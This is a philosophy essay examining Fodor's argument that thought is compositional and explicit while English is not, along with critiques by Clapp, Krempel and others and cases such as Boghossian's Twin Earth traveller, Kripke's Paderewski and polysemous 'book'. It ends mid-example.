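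Krempel discusses a 2012 critique of Fodor by the philosopher Lenny Clapp that involves a much stronger kind of compositionality. Clapp takes the content of a sentence or thought to be a proposition, understood as a set of conditions under which it is true. This kind, truth-conditional compositionality, requires the parts and their arrangement to determine those conditions. Other kinds are of intermediate strength. Szabó, for example, distinguishes a sentence's character, which is its meaning apart from any context, from its content on a particular occasion.

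| What the parts and their arrangement determine | Does "It is three o'clock" qualify? |
|---|---|
| Some meaning, by any function at all | Yes, as almost anything would |
| A standing meaning, the same on every occasion | It seems so |
| The content on an occasion, once context has given each part its value | Only if some part stands for the afternoon |
| The whole proposition, with no help from context | No |

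Context dependence is a problem for Fodor only when the context lies outside the sentence. Jönsson asked him about "big ant", since a big ant is not a big thing. Fodor answered that the phrase entails "big for an ant" and that nothing is wrong with this entailment. The word "ant" supplies the standard of size, but no word in "It is three o'clock" specifies morning or afternoon.

Fodor's example therefore counts against English only by the standards in the last two rows of the table. His argument works only if thought does better than English by one of those standards. Clapp considered three reasons to believe that it does and found them all inadequate.

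### "A thought just is its content"

Vicente and Martínez-Manrique thought Fodor's remark that a thought "just is its content" was badly put, but the 2001 argument uses it to distinguish thoughts from sentences. An English sentence can have fewer parts than its content because the two are distinct. If a thought and its content are the same thing, neither can have a part that the other lacks.

This confuses the vehicle with the content. The compositionality requirement applies to whatever represents the proposition in somebody's head, which Fodor's own theory of belief keeps distinct from the proposition. It is an open question whether that representation has a part for every part of the proposition.

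Vicente and Martínez-Manrique repair the argument by making its claim about the vehicle of thought, and they support that claim with the regress of interpretation. But the regress ends as soon as the mind can use a symbol without interpreting it, whether or not the symbol is explicit.

Krempel raises the separate problem that thoughts might be explicit without being compositional. Nothing rules out in advance that every thought is explicit about its content but has no parts. The strength of this objection depends on what "explicit" means. If one lantern in a tower means that the enemy is coming by land and two mean by sea, the message is complete and never varies, but no part of the signal stands for the enemy. The signal is therefore inexplicit by Elugardo's two-way standard, and thoughts without parts could be explicit only if their contents had no parts either. But if we define explicitness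 in terms of parts, we are assuming that thoughts have parts, and we still need an argument for that.

### Swapping John and Mary

Systematicity might seem to provide that argument. Suppose that Ann tells Ben, "John is ready and Mary is recovering." Ben knows that John is lecturing this afternoon and that Mary broke her leg, so he takes Ann to mean:

- John is ready to give a lecture, and Mary is recovering from a broken leg.

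Now swap the names, to get "Mary is ready and John is recovering." Ben understands this sentence too, as does anyone who understands the original, and this is just the kind of pattern that Fodor appeals to. But Ben does not yet know what would make the new sentence true. If only the names changed places, it would mean:

- Mary is ready to give a lecture, and John is recovering from a broken leg.

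Someone who actually said it would probably mean something else, perhaps that Mary is ready to leave hospital and that John is recovering from his lecture. Only Ben's grasp of a standing meaning carries over from one sentence to the other. Systematicity is good evidence that English words and grammar determine standing meanings, but it is not evidence that they determine truth conditions.

The same is true of thought. Ben's inner symbol READY might always mean ready to lecture, in which case swapping the names gives a thought with definite truth conditions. Or READY might leave the purpose open, as the English word does, and something else in Ben's mind might settle it on each occasion. He could swap the names equally easily either way, so his ability to do it doesn't show which kind of symbol he has.

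A defender of Fodor could describe Ben's ability more fully by noting that anyone who can think that John is ready to lecture and Mary is recovering from a broken leg can also think that Mary is ready to lecture and John is recovering from a broken leg. That is true, and symbols for the lecture and the leg would explain it. But English speakers can make the same swap in the longer English sentences, so by the same reasoning those sentences would be compositional.

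Systematicity does require inner symbols to contribute the same thing wherever they occur. Werning describes an early proposal by Paul Smolensky for representing complex ideas in a network of simple connected units, where the pattern for COFFEE in CUP WITH COFFEE need not be the same as in GLASS WITH COFFEE. Fodor objected that a mind built this way might be able to think of a cup with coffee and a glass with tea, but not of a cup with tea and a glass with coffee. Werning adds that someone who can think about red coats and old herrings may be unable to think about red herrings, in the sense of distractions, because "red" and "herring" do not make their usual contributions to the idiom. The English word "ready" also contributes the same thing wherever it occurs, so long as its contribution is its standing meaning.

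### Counting the parts

Perhaps thought is compositional because, unlike a sentence, it cannot leave anything out. We can check this by counting. Suppose that the speaker who says "It is three o'clock" is in Paris:

| | Hour | Half of the day | Place | Present time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition | three o'clock | afternoon | Paris | now |
| Sentence | "three o'clock" | nothing | nothing | "is" |
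| Speaker's mental representation | presumably a symbol | unknown | unknown | unknown |

On this count the proposition has four parts and the sentence has words for two of them. Fodor shows that the sentence is inexplicit by comparing it with the thought it expresses. To show that the thought is explicit, he would have to compare the speaker's mental representation with the proposition and find four parts in it. Instead he compares the thought with its content after declaring them identical, so they are bound to match. He therefore lacks a reason to fill in the last row of the table with symbols.

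Clapp argues that some thoughts probably do not have a part for everything in the proposition they express. Clapp's example is people like Perry's Z-landers, whose thoughts about rain have no part for the place where it is raining. Clapp concludes that if such gaps show that language is not compositional, they show the same about thought.

Krempel thinks this doesn't apply to Fodor, who never says that the content of a thought is a set of truth conditions. On Krempel's reading, Fodor recognises no separate proposition that the thought must match. The thought has its own meaning, which its parts may determine even if they don't determine when the thought is true. Clapp accepts that thought may have some such content other than truth conditions, and that it may be compositional.

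But if we allow thought a meaning that falls short of truth conditions, we should allow English one too. "It is three o'clock" has a standing meaning, and the fact that the sentence doesn't specify the afternoon does not show that its words fail to determine that meaning. Elugardo and Krempel both mention this defense of English, which separates a sentence's content from the thought a speaker uses it to express. Fodor needs a single kind of compositionality that thought has and English lacks. We have no good reason to believe that thought has the truth-conditional kind, and English seems to have the weaker kind.

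### The charge of circularity

Krempel's main objection is that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Fodor considers "It is three o'clock" inadequate because its parts do not match the parts of the thought, and he has already assumed that the thought is the sentence's content. Someone who believes that thought gets its content from language has no reason to accept that assumption. They could say that the sentence means what its words mean, and that the speaker relies on daylight to make it obvious that it is afternoon.

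Fodor could restate his premise to say only that the sentence and the thought have the same content, leaving open which got it from the other. An opponent could still reject this premise, but it would no longer presuppose that thought has its content first.

The circularity is harder to remove from Fodor's claims about thought itself. Krempel explains that Fodor thinks thoughts cannot be inexplicit because they do not get their content from anything outside them. If thoughts got their content from sentences, they could be as inexplicit as Fodor believes sentences are. So he cannot use the explicitness of thought to show that its content does not come from elsewhere.

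Fodor could drop the claim about explicitness. His three premises, if true, already imply that thought has underived content and is therefore compositional. But the argument would then depend heavily on the premise that underived content must be compositional, and his support for that premise came largely from language.

### Fodor's older arguments and his reply

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor argued from the systematicity of English to that of thought. According to *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought*, he linked the two by claiming that language exists to express what people think. If understanding a sentence means grasping the thought it expresses, then anyone who understands sentences systematically must also think systematically. Compositionality explains the systematicity of English, so it is reasonable to suppose that it also explains the systematicity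 of thought. A year later, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn wrote that English sentences must be "compositional to some serious extent".

Both Clapp and Krempel notice that the 2001 argument undermines this inference. If English is systematic and productive without being compositional, then something other than compositionality must explain why it is systematic and productive, and the same thing might explain why thought is too. Krempel also finds that Fodor takes both sides in the 2001 paper, writing that human language could not be productive and systematic without being compositional and, a few pages later, that it is "pretty clearly not compositional". Jönsson pointed out that in a 2002 book with Ernie Lepore, Fodor went back to saying that language is compositional.

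Fodor answered in that interview that he had "an exoteric and an esoteric doctrine". In arguments with behaviourists he had only needed to show that something was compositional, and it did not matter whether the real source was language or thought. He used language as the example because the data about it are relatively public. Privately, he guessed that natural languages have a syntax but no semantics, and that they express thoughts, which do have a semantics. When Jönsson asked why the systematicity of thought should be evidence of compositionality if the systematicity of language is not, Fodor replied that language can inherit systematicity from thought, but not the other way round.

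In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor still holds that thought can be systematic and productive only if the content of BROWN DOG is built from simpler contents. Krempel quotes him as inclined to believe that the apparent productivity and systematicity of language are "parasitic on that of the thoughts they are used to express". He also argues that logical form is a level of description of mentalese, not of English. So when others defend the compositionality of English by finding unpronounced words for "here" and "now" in "It is three o'clock", he can answer that any such elements belong to the thought. He complained to Jönsson and Brinck that linguists assign about thirty-two clauses to "John runs", which he found hard to believe, and suspected that they do so only because they assume English must be compositional at some level.

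A photographer who numbers her prints has a system that inherits its systematicity from the pictures. If she can photograph Louise standing behind Abdel, she can photograph Abdel standing behind Louise, and each picture will have a number. The numbers are as systematic as the pictures, although no part of the number 57 stands for Louise. But knowing what print 57 shows doesn't let anyone work out what print 58 shows. By contrast, English speakers regularly work out what new sentences mean from the words and their order. Krempel similarly finds it strange to suppose that nothing in English itself relates "John loves Mary" to "Mary loves John".

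The best reply on Fodor's behalf is that English, unlike the numbers, has words that correspond regularly to concepts and a syntax that indicates how to combine them. A hearer uses these, and the context where there are gaps, to assemble a sentence of mentalese, which has a semantics. This explains how people understand new sentences, and it fits everything Fodor says in *LOT 2*. However, it is very close to Krempel's own suggestion that English is compositional to a degree. On both views, the words and grammar of "It is three o'clock" limit what a speaker can mean by it without fixing it completely. The only difference is that Fodor would not call this contribution a meaning.

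If a degree of compositionality is enough to explain productivity and systematicity in English, they no longer show that a system with underived content must be strictly compositional. Krempel mentions that Jesse Prinz has defended a similar view about thought, on which people can combine concepts compositionally but do not always do so, and productivity and systematicity require only this ability. Thought and language would then both be compositional enough, so compositionality gives no reason to think that thought, rather than language, has its content first.

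### Other reasons to put thought first

Fodor's conclusion could still be right, and he had reasons for it before 2001 that have nothing to do with inexplicit sentences. Vicente and Martínez Manrique, in *La relatividad lingüística en los tiempos del mentalés*, discuss two of them, from *The Language of Thought*. The first is that animals and infants think, although they have no public language. The second is that children learn what words mean by forming and testing hypotheses, such as that "cat" applies to exactly the things a certain concept applies to, so they must already have a medium in which to form them. Some philosophers deny that animals and infants really think, and the claim about hypotheses leads Fodor to a view that is hard to accept, that all the concepts of mentalese are innate.

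The ambiguity of words supports a more limited priority for thought. Krempel, who rejects the argument from compositionality, still finds it intuitive that what a speaker has in mind explains which meaning an ambiguous word has on a given occasion. The word "case" in the headline about the drunk referred to a lawsuit because the writer was thinking of one. "It is three o'clock" conveyed something about the afternoon because the speaker had the afternoon in mind, or could at least rely on it. This part of Fodor's argument survives the criticisms because it doesn't require thought to be compositional in any special way. But it explains only what a sentence means on a given occasion, not how "case" came to have a meaning to do with lawsuits.

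It also leaves open what language the writer was thinking in. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique observe that the argument about children shows only that people think before they learn a public language. Fodor accepted that public words might later enter into thinking as abbreviations for complex mentalese formulas. Someone who believes that the headline writer was thinking in English can still agree with Fodor that the thought explains the meaning of the printed word. On this view, the word "case" in the writer's head was already about a lawsuit, perhaps because of its links with what the writer knew about the trial, and the printed word got its meaning from the word in the writer's head.

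## Thoughts that seem ambiguous or incomplete

The people in the examples so far have mostly known what they had in mind. The headline writer was thinking of a lawsuit, and the woman on her way to the bank was thinking of cash. Philosophers have described other people who leave out part of what they think, who confuse two things under one mental name, or whose concepts seem to cover two different sorts of thing. Some of these cases would be counterexamples to the premise that whatever people think in must be explicit.

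Calling someone's thought ambiguous or incomplete can mean several things. The thought may have had an unspecific content, like the thought that Ann is visiting an aunt. It may have had an incomplete vehicle, so that nothing in the thinker's head stood for part of the content. Or one type of mental symbol may have had several meanings, which is the only one of these cases that involves ambiguity.

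| Claim | Inner symbols | What makes the thought true |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecific content | ANN VISITS AN AUNT | A visit to an aunt on either side |
| Incomplete vehicle | IT IS RAINING | Rain in one place, for which there is no symbol |
| Ambiguous symbol | ANN IS AT THE BANK | On one occasion Ann's being by the river, on another her being at Barclays |

Picazo uses a different pair of notions in *Are mental representations underdeterminacy-free?*. Leaving indexicals aside, a mental sentence is type-underdetermined if two tokens of it can differ in truth value although the facts are the same. Incomplete vehicles and ambiguous symbols both make a sentence type-underdetermined. Unspecific contents do not, because all tokens of the thought about Ann's aunt are true if any of them is. A single token is underdetermined if it is true in some circumstances, false in others and neither in the rest.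 The party host's thought about the beer may be underdetermined in this way. So may the thought that the two friends on the hill had about the town, if the houses would be pleasant to live in and the farms across the river would not.

Picazo argues that mental representations are underdetermined as tokens, and that nobody has shown they aren't also underdetermined as types. English sentences have a definite structure without having definite truth conditions. Mental sentences also have a definite structure, so anyone who thinks their truth conditions are more definite than those of English sentences needs a reason other than structure.

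### Rain in Z-land

Perry's Z-landers are the standard example of an incomplete vehicle. They live in a small place that they never leave, have no contact with people elsewhere, and have no name for where they live. When a Z-lander sees rain, he thinks IT IS RAINING and looks for his umbrella. According to Perry, the thought is true if and only if it is raining in Z-land, since rain there is what causes such thoughts and what the umbrella keeps off. But nothing in the Z-lander's head stands for Z-land, so Perry says that the belief concerns Z-land without being about it.

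Ball's example of a computer in *Indexicality, Transparency, and Mental Files* suggests that a Z-lander could think about rain in Z-land without representing the place, although Ball uses the example for a different purpose. The computer counts the ticks of a clock and opens a new file at every tick, labelled with the count. It always puts information about the present into the newest file, and if a user asks for the temperature now, it looks up the reading there. No file has the label "now", and the newest file is the record of the present only because of how the program uses it. A Z-lander's mind could likewise treat all its information about rain as information about Z-land, simply by acting on it there.

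Clapp extends the example to an ordinary belief that some leaves are green. Suppose a man walking in a wood notices the green leaves, and he has never come across a painted leaf. His belief may be true only if the leaves are naturally green. His inner sentence could still consist of only LEAVES and GREEN, because natural colour and visible colour have always matched in his life, just as rain in Z-land and rain that matters have always been the same for the Z-landers. If so, incomplete vehicles are common.

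An opponent can reply that these thoughts never had such specific contents. The Z-lander's thought could have the location-neutral content that *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* gives to "It's raining", and his vehicle would then leave nothing out. But that content is true if it is raining anywhere. When the Z-lander thinks on a dry day that it is not raining, he would be wrong if it was raining somewhere else on Earth. Nearly all such thoughts would be false, and it would be a mystery why they were such a good guide to when he could leave his umbrella at home.

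A better version of the reply treats the content as true at some places and false at others, much as "It is raining" is true at some times and false at others. The Z-lander's thought is true today at Z-land, which is where it needs to be true. The vehicle then matches the content again, but the content is no longer a complete proposition, so the defender of the first premise has to give up the idea that every thought is true or false without qualification.

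The reply is more convincing about the man in the wood. He has no opinion about painted leaves. His belief might be true of leaves that are green all through, false of brown leaves, and neither true nor false of brown leaves painted green. The belief would then be underdetermined in Picazo's token-by-token sense, and nothing in its content would be missing from its vehicle. This account would not work for Travis's botanist, who does have an opinion about painted leaves.

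### The traveller and the two liquids

The Z-landers use each symbol with one meaning, but Paul Boghossian has described a traveller who appears to use one symbol with two meanings and cannot discover this by thinking about it.

The example depends on externalism and on a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. People there call it "water". Externalists hold that when these people use the word, both it and their thoughts refer to XYZ, although nobody on either planet could tell the liquids apart without a laboratory. Philosophers call the Twin Earth concept *twater*. The philosopher Tyler Burge then imagined someone who moves between the planets without knowing it and stays on each long enough to acquire the concepts people use there.

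Boghossian, in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, argues that such a traveller keeps the old concept alongside the new one. When he remembers a lake he visited on Earth, he is thinking about water, and when he thinks about his present surroundings, he is thinking about twater. He does not notice the difference, since he believes that he has a single concept. One day on Twin Earth, he reasons as follows:

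1. Whoever floats on water gets wet.
2. Pavarotti once floated on water.
3. So Pavarotti once got wet.

If the general belief in step 1 is about twater and the memory in step 2 is about water, the conclusion does not follow, but it happens to be true, so the mistake does no harm. In another example, from Boghossian's (2010) *The transparency of mental content revisited*, the traveller remembers the lake on Earth, looks at one on Twin Earth, and thinks, "There was water in that lake and there is water in this lake, so there is water in both lakes." Each premise is true in the sense he has in mind, but the conclusion is false because one lake contains water and the other contains twater.

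The philosopher Stephen Schiffer restated Boghossian's position in terms of mentalese in 1992. If people think in a language of thought, then a type of mentalese expression can be ambiguous even though each of its tokens is unambiguous. Each time the traveller uses his inner symbol WATER, it stands for only one of the two liquids, but not always the same one. The first premise rules this out because it requires stable content.

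Boghossian was not trying to show that thoughts are ambiguous. He was looking for a difficulty in externalism, and he found it in what he calls the transparency of thought, which has two parts:

- Transparency of sameness: if two of a person's current thoughts use the same concept, the person can know this by introspection.
- Transparency of difference: if two of a person's current thoughts use different concepts, the person can know this by introspection.

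The traveller violates the transparency of difference. Boghossian illustrates a violation of the transparency of sameness with a boy who learns the word "chat" from a French nanny without ever seeing a cat, and comes to believe that all *chats* have tails. Later, he visits English cousins who own a Manx cat and concludes that not all cats have tails. Many externalists would credit him with the concept of a cat both times, because he defers to people who use the words competently. He has contradicted himself, but he cannot discover this by reflection alone.

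Boghossian thinks these failures matter because of three statements that are each attractive and cannot all be true:

1. A rational person can avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by reflection alone.
2. The traveller cannot avoid them by reflection alone.
3. The traveller is rational.

The reason to accept the first statement is that people distinguish between lacking information and reasoning badly with it. Someone deceived into a false belief may be perfectly rational, because being irrational means mishandling the information one has. The traveller seems only to lack a fact about chemistry. Boghossian argues that if externalism makes the traveller's ignorance look like bad logic, it has blurred this distinction.

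### Replies on the traveller's behalf

The philosopher Michael Tye replied that the traveller never has both concepts, because after each move the new concept replaces the old one, so he cannot equivocate between them. The drawback of this view is that it changes what his childhood memories are about. When he remembers swimming in a lake on Earth, he would now be remembering, falsely, that he swam in XYZ.

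Burge let the traveller keep both concepts but denied that he mixes them in a single piece of reasoning. Memory carries the content of one step forward to the next, as "it" takes its reference from "the lake" in "Ann found the lake and swam in it". Schiffer had suggested something similar in 1992. If this is how reasoning works, the three uses of "water" in the inference about the lakes all have the same meaning, and the inference is valid. Boghossian objects, as others had before him, that the meaning would then depend on which premise the traveller happened to think of first:

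| The reasoning starts from | "Water" means | There was water in that lake | There is water in this lake | There is water in both lakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memory of Earth | Water | True | False | False |
| The lake in view | Twater | False | True | False |

This dependence on order is odd, though perhaps not absurd, since the reference of "it" also depends on what came before. But even if Burge is right, the symbol WATER stands for one liquid when the traveller reasons from the memory and for the other when the traveller reasons from the view. So Burge's reply defends the traveller's logic but does not restore the first premise. It resembles Reyle's use of an index to keep one reading throughout an argument.

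Robert Stalnaker, another externalist, suggests that such reasoning is valid because it includes an unstated premise, which is false. In his example, John sees the bow of one ship and the stern of another in a harbour and takes them for a single ship. Pointing at the bow, he thinks that this ship is an aircraft carrier. Pointing at the stern, he thinks that this ship is British, and he concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. Stalnaker proposes that John takes for granted that this ship is that one, which would make his mistake about ships rather than logic.

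Boghossian doubts that the proposal works for the traveller. John has two ways of picking out what he sees, so he could understand someone who told him that this ship is not that one. The traveller has only one word. If a friend told him that this water is not water, he would hear a contradiction, and would understand the friend only after a good deal of instruction about the two liquids. Boghossian thinks that being ready to accept something after instruction is not enough for taking it for granted now. Otherwise, anyone who wrote an incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could count as having presupposed whatever results would fill the gap.

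In their 2012 book, Mark Sainsbury and Tye more radically denied that rational people can always avoid simple fallacies. They compared the traveller with someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs and that Rudolph is a reindeer, and concludes that Rudolph has four legs, not realising that the speaker used "Rudolph" for a reindeer in the premise and for a man in the conclusion. The hearer has behaved reasonably, and they suggested that the traveller is likewise rational if he rationally believes that his reasoning contains no fallacy.

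Boghossian objects that the traveller would need to have beliefs about his own concepts, and plenty of people who reason perfectly well have never thought about concepts. The traveller's belief that his reasoning is sound would also have to be rational, which on the same account might require another belief about that belief, and so on. Sainsbury and Tye answered that the traveller only has to treat his uses of "water" as uses of one concept, without believing anything about concepts, and that this is reasonable when he has no grounds for suspicion. Boghossian is somewhat sympathetic but replies that careless people also treat their reasoning as sound without suspecting anything. His example is a television pundit who praised self-reliance by recalling a time on welfare when nobody helped him.

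Other philosophers accept that the traveller reasons badly. Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria hold that rationality is partly a matter of luck, as morality may be, and that the traveller is unlucky. De Sá Pereira (2019), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, goes further and holds that only logical and formal abilities are in the head. On this view, the traveller grasps the logical form of his reasoning but does not know what fills it, so he does not know which piece of reasoning he is carrying out, even if Burge is right about memory. This reply accepts the ambiguous symbol most openly.

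### How often could this happen?

Struble (2012), in *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning*, describes a variant of the Twin Earth case in which somebody replaces all the tigers around a person with "tiggers", a different species that looks and behaves just like tigers. The person may come to have thoughts about both species and may rationally equivocate between them. But Struble stresses that such cases are abnormal and calls content "translucent". By this Struble means that in any normal situation a rational person can keep track of sameness and difference by reason alone, and only very unusual mistakes about the environment can defeat that ability.

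Boghossian thinks the problem would be much more widespread if the meanings of people's concepts depended on the experts in their community, as Burge holds. If doctors in one country apply the name of a disease to more conditions than doctors in another do, a patient who moves between the two countries and always defers to the local doctors could acquire two concepts under one name. This example doesn't require a science-fiction scenario. How common such cases are depends on how often communities differ without anyone noticing, and on whether Burge is right about deference. So it is hard to say how many ambiguous inner symbols externalism implies, but it does imply that they are possible.

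Manuel Pérez Otero reversed the argument in a paper to which Boghossian (2014) responded in *Reply to Otero's "Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed"*. Pérez Otero argued that the traveller is a problem for every theory of content, and that externalists have better solutions than their opponents. He suspected that this was because the example used a person's name, Pavarotti, and externalism is especially plausible for names.

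Boghossian answers that he was more interested in "water" than in "Pavarotti". If only names caused trouble, an externalist could ignore beliefs involving names when assessing a person's rationality. People already do this with beliefs about things they point at. Someone who sees the same apple twice and takes it for two apples may believe that this one is wholesome and that one is not, and nobody calls this irrational. But if the externalist also ignored beliefs involving general words such as "water", hardly any beliefs would be left to assess.

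Boghossian agrees with Pérez Otero that transparency is a challenge for any theory, but he points out that non-externalists can ignore the traveller's surroundings and identify his thoughts in a narrow, "syntactic" way. The inference about Pavarotti is then valid. This fits well with the idea of a mechanical reasoner, which would find the same shape in both premises. It also offers a way to deny that WATER is ambiguous, because the symbol could have one unchanging narrow content that picks out different liquids in different surroundings. An account of that content would have to explain how it differs from the meaning of an indexical such as "here", because a symbol with a constant meaning is still not explicit if the surroundings determine which liquid it picks out.

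A defender of unambiguous mentalese could also insist that symbols with different contents are different symbols. The traveller would then have WATER₁ for the liquid on Earth and WATER₂ for the liquid on Twin Earth, and neither would be ambiguous. But this reply undermines one of the main reasons for believing that mentalese is unambiguous, which was that separate symbols would keep a mechanical reasoner from equivocating. The traveller's mind combines WATER₁ with WATER₂ as freely as if they were one symbol, so distinguishing them by content doesn't prevent the mistake about the lakes. If one counts symbols by their roles in reasoning, as Schneider does, the two are nearly the same symbol, because the traveller's mind combines them so freely.

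Jackman (2015), in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, thinks that reference can shift in less exotic cases without any ambiguity. In one example, Frank, an adopted boy, has covered his school in graffiti. The thought that the principal should call Frank's mother is about the woman who is raising him, but the thought that Frank gets his freckles from his mother is about the woman who gave birth to him. A speaker who has never heard of adoption might have both thoughts. She has no reason to keep two entries for "mother" in her mental lexicon, so Jackman concludes that she has one, whose reference depends on which of her beliefs about mothers matters most at the time.

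Jackman's principle is that, when a person's beliefs conflict, a word refers to whatever preserves the beliefs the person would keep after discovering the conflict. For example, Burge imagined a man who believes that the "arthritis" in his joints has spread to his thigh, although doctors use the word only for joints. When he consults his doctor, he would defer to medical opinion, so he means arthritis. When he tells his brother that his arthritis is too bad for him to mow the lawn, he may mean a broader ailment that thighs can also have. Jackman denies that the word is ambiguous in either case, and that seems right if ambiguity requires separate entries in a lexicon. But the first premise requires more than a single entry for each symbol. If MOTHER refers to one woman in the thought about graffiti and another in the thought about freckles, the symbol does not have a fixed content, even if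 this variation is not called ambiguity.

### One man with two names, and two ants with one

Kripke's puzzle about Paderewski seems at first to involve another ambiguous thought. Peter goes to a concert by the pianist Ignacy Paderewski and concludes that Paderewski has musical talent. Later, he hears a politician called Paderewski speak at a rally and does not realise that he is the same man. Peter believes that no politician has musical talent, so he concludes that this Paderewski has none. He therefore sincerely accepts both "Paderewski has musical talent" and "Paderewski does not have musical talent", although "Paderewski" is a single English name for one person.

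Writing *T* for "has musical talent" and *a* for Paderewski, the English sentences give Peter a contradiction:

*T*(*a*) and not *T*(*a*)

But Peter is not confused about logic, and no amount of thought would reveal his mistake. Fodor's solution in *LOT 2* is that Peter has two names in mentalese, both of which he pronounces "Paderewski". His beliefs then have different shapes:

*T*(*a*₁) and not *T*(*a*₂)

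A mechanical reasoner would find no contradiction in this pair, so it would have no reason to reject either. If Fodor is right, the case supports a separate code, because Peter's thoughts contain a distinction that the public name lacks. But someone who holds that Peter thinks in English can say that his mental dictionary has two entries with the same sound, as it does for "bat".

De Sá Pereira discusses a similar solution in terms of mental files, which are inner records that each collect what a person takes to be information about one thing. Peter has one file for the pianist and another for the politician. De Sá Pereira grants that Peter is doing his best from his own point of view, but argues that because both files are about the same man, Peter still believes a contradiction, which he cannot see. The disagreement is about whether to judge Peter by his vehicles, which are consistent,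 or by their contents, which are not, at least if the content of a name is simply the person it names. Either way, neither of his inner names is ambiguous, because an ambiguous symbol stands for more than one thing and both of his stand for the same man.

The philosopher Joseph Camp's example, in his 2002 book *Confusion*, comes closer to ambiguity. Fred owns an ant colony and thinks it contains one big ant, which he calls "Charley". It actually contains two, and Fred never realises that he is seeing different ones. Suppose he notices on Monday that one has a damaged leg, sees the other eating honey on Tuesday, and concludes that an ant with a damaged leg has eaten honey. What does his inner name CHARLEY refer to?

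If the name is ambiguous, Fred has equivocated, like the traveller. But an ambiguous word has at least two meanings that a speaker can choose between, and Fred has never used "Charley" for one ant as opposed to the other. His intentions give no reason to read the name as the Monday ant in one thought and the Tuesday ant in the next. The only reason to do so is that a different ant was in front of him each time, and even that reason is missing when he lies in bed wondering whether Charley is hungry. Camp holds that this kind of confusion is not ambiguity, and that it would be unfair to accuse Fred of bad logic. He proposes a way to assess Fred's inferences without settling which ant Fred means.

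François Recanati's theory of mental files gives another account of confusion. As Ball explains it, a file should get its information from only one thing. If it gets information from more than one, it refers to the dominant source, or to nothing if no source is dominant. Ball's example is a person who sees a grey bird, wrongly remembers it as the one that was eating fish last Tuesday, and hears from a friend, who is looking at a third bird, that it is a fulmar. The person puts all this in one file and infers that some fulmars eat fish. The information used in this inference came from the two birds that the person is not looking at. Ball finds it hard to determine what the file refers to, but is somewhat attracted to the idea that it refers to nothing during the inference.

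On Recanati's theory, the dominant source can change with the person's purposes, so one file could refer to the bird in view while the person is thinking about its colour and to nothing a moment later. Fred's file might likewise refer to the Monday ant when he is worrying about the leg. If its reference shifts in this way, the file has no constant content, and Fred has the kind of symbol that the first premise rules out. But if CHARLEY refers to neither ant, Fred's thought is incomplete for a different reason, which is that it contains a name with no bearer. On Camp's account, too, Fred has no definite thought about a particular ant. Fred lacks an explicit thought on all of these accounts, but only the one on which the reference shifts comes close to making the name ambiguous.

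### One concept for volumes and texts

The examples of the ants and the traveller involve mistakes, but polysemous words suggest that ordinary concepts may have several meanings even when nobody is mistaken. A book is something a person can drop and also something a person can memorise. If a shelf holds only three copies of *Emma*, it holds three books if we count copies and one if we count works.

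In *Polysemy and Thought* (2021), Jake Quilty-Dunn proposes that people use one mental symbol for both senses of "book". He agrees with Fodor that a concept such as BOOK is a symbol without parts. But on his account, the symbol points to a place in memory that holds information about paper and covers as well as plots and arguments. The mind draws on this information to settle which sense is relevant, but it does not always have to, so a thought can contain an ambiguity that the thinker never resolves.

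Carston instead treats thoughts as definite and places the variety in the relation between words and concepts. The word "book" can lead a hearer to a concept of volumes or to a separate concept of texts. Hearers can also form new concepts for the occasion, which Carston calls ad hoc concepts. In Picazo's example, a woman tells a friend that she wants to meet some bachelors. The word's usual concept covers all unmarried men, but the friend knows that she hopes to marry and so forms a narrower concept, BACHELOR\*, that leaves out ineligible men. Hearers can also broaden a concept, so that HEXAGONAL\* applies to France although France is not a geometrical hexagon.

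Picazo doubts that the new concepts are any more definite than the words. If BACHELOR\* combines existing concepts, such as being unmarried and being willing to settle down, we should expect it to leave open as much as the corresponding words do. It would be unclear, for example, whether it covers a man halfway through a divorce or one whose religious wedding has no legal standing. If BACHELOR\* is instead a simple symbol, Picazo argues, then Carston cannot defend definite mental sentences by appealing to people's ability to build new thoughts from existing parts. The objection shows that Carston has not explained where the definiteness comes from, but not that a person who forms BACHELOR\* has no definite group of men in mind.

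The dispute between one concept and several is hardest to settle for sentences that use both senses at once, such as "Ann has a book that is heavy but badly argued". Volumes are heavy and texts are badly argued. A defender of separate concepts can hold that the inner sentence spells out what the English sentence runs together:

∃*x* ∃*y* (Volume(*x*) ∧ Has(Ann, *x*) ∧ Text(*y*) ∧ Contains(*x*, *y*) ∧ Heavy(*x*) ∧ BadlyArgued(*y*))

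This formula is fine and contains nothing ambiguous, but it needs a relation between volumes and texts that no English word in the sentence expresses. Numbers make the formulas more complicated. "Ann picked up and mastered three books" seems false if she picked up three copies of one text or a single volume containing three novels. Its counterpart in the language of thought would therefore have to count volumes and texts separately, although the sentence contains only one "three". This is possible, but it attributes a lot of hidden structure to someone who has just heard an easy sentence.

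On the other hand, the sentence about Ann's heavy book doesn't sound like a joke, unlike the one about light colours and feathers, and this is some evidence that the two senses share a concept. Perhaps BOOK is a general concept that covers both volumes and texts, as AUNT covers both sides of the family, and so is unspecific rather than ambiguous. But then a person who counted everything the concept covers would find four books on the shelf with the copies of *Emma*, three volumes and a text, and nobody gives that answer. A supporter of the general concept could reply that the context always limits the count to things of one sort, as it limits "every beer" to certain bottles.

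David Liebesman and Ofra Magidor defend a different account in their 2025 book *Property Versatility and Copredication*, which locates the flexibility in the properties instead of the noun. On their view, volumes and texts can both be informative, and both can be on a shelf. If they are right, a sentence that describes a book as heavy and badly argued can be about a single thing, without a switch between senses. The proposal removes the need for an ambiguous symbol in these sentences, but it doesn't explain the two ways of counting copies of *Emma*.

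Polysemous concepts might seem to threaten people's ability to build complex thoughts, since it would be unclear what each part contributed. Words provide a reason not to assume this. Ramchand (2019) points out that ordinary words such as nouns and adjectives are polysemous and nevertheless combine productively with each other. If English can do both, then BOOK could have several senses and still occur in indefinitely many thoughts. Whether the combinations would have definite truth conditions is another matter, and there the mechanical reasoner's problem comes back. Suppose that a library has ten thousand volumes, consisting of two copies each of five thousand texts, and that Ann has read every text:

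1. The library has ten thousand books.
2. Ann has read every book in the library.
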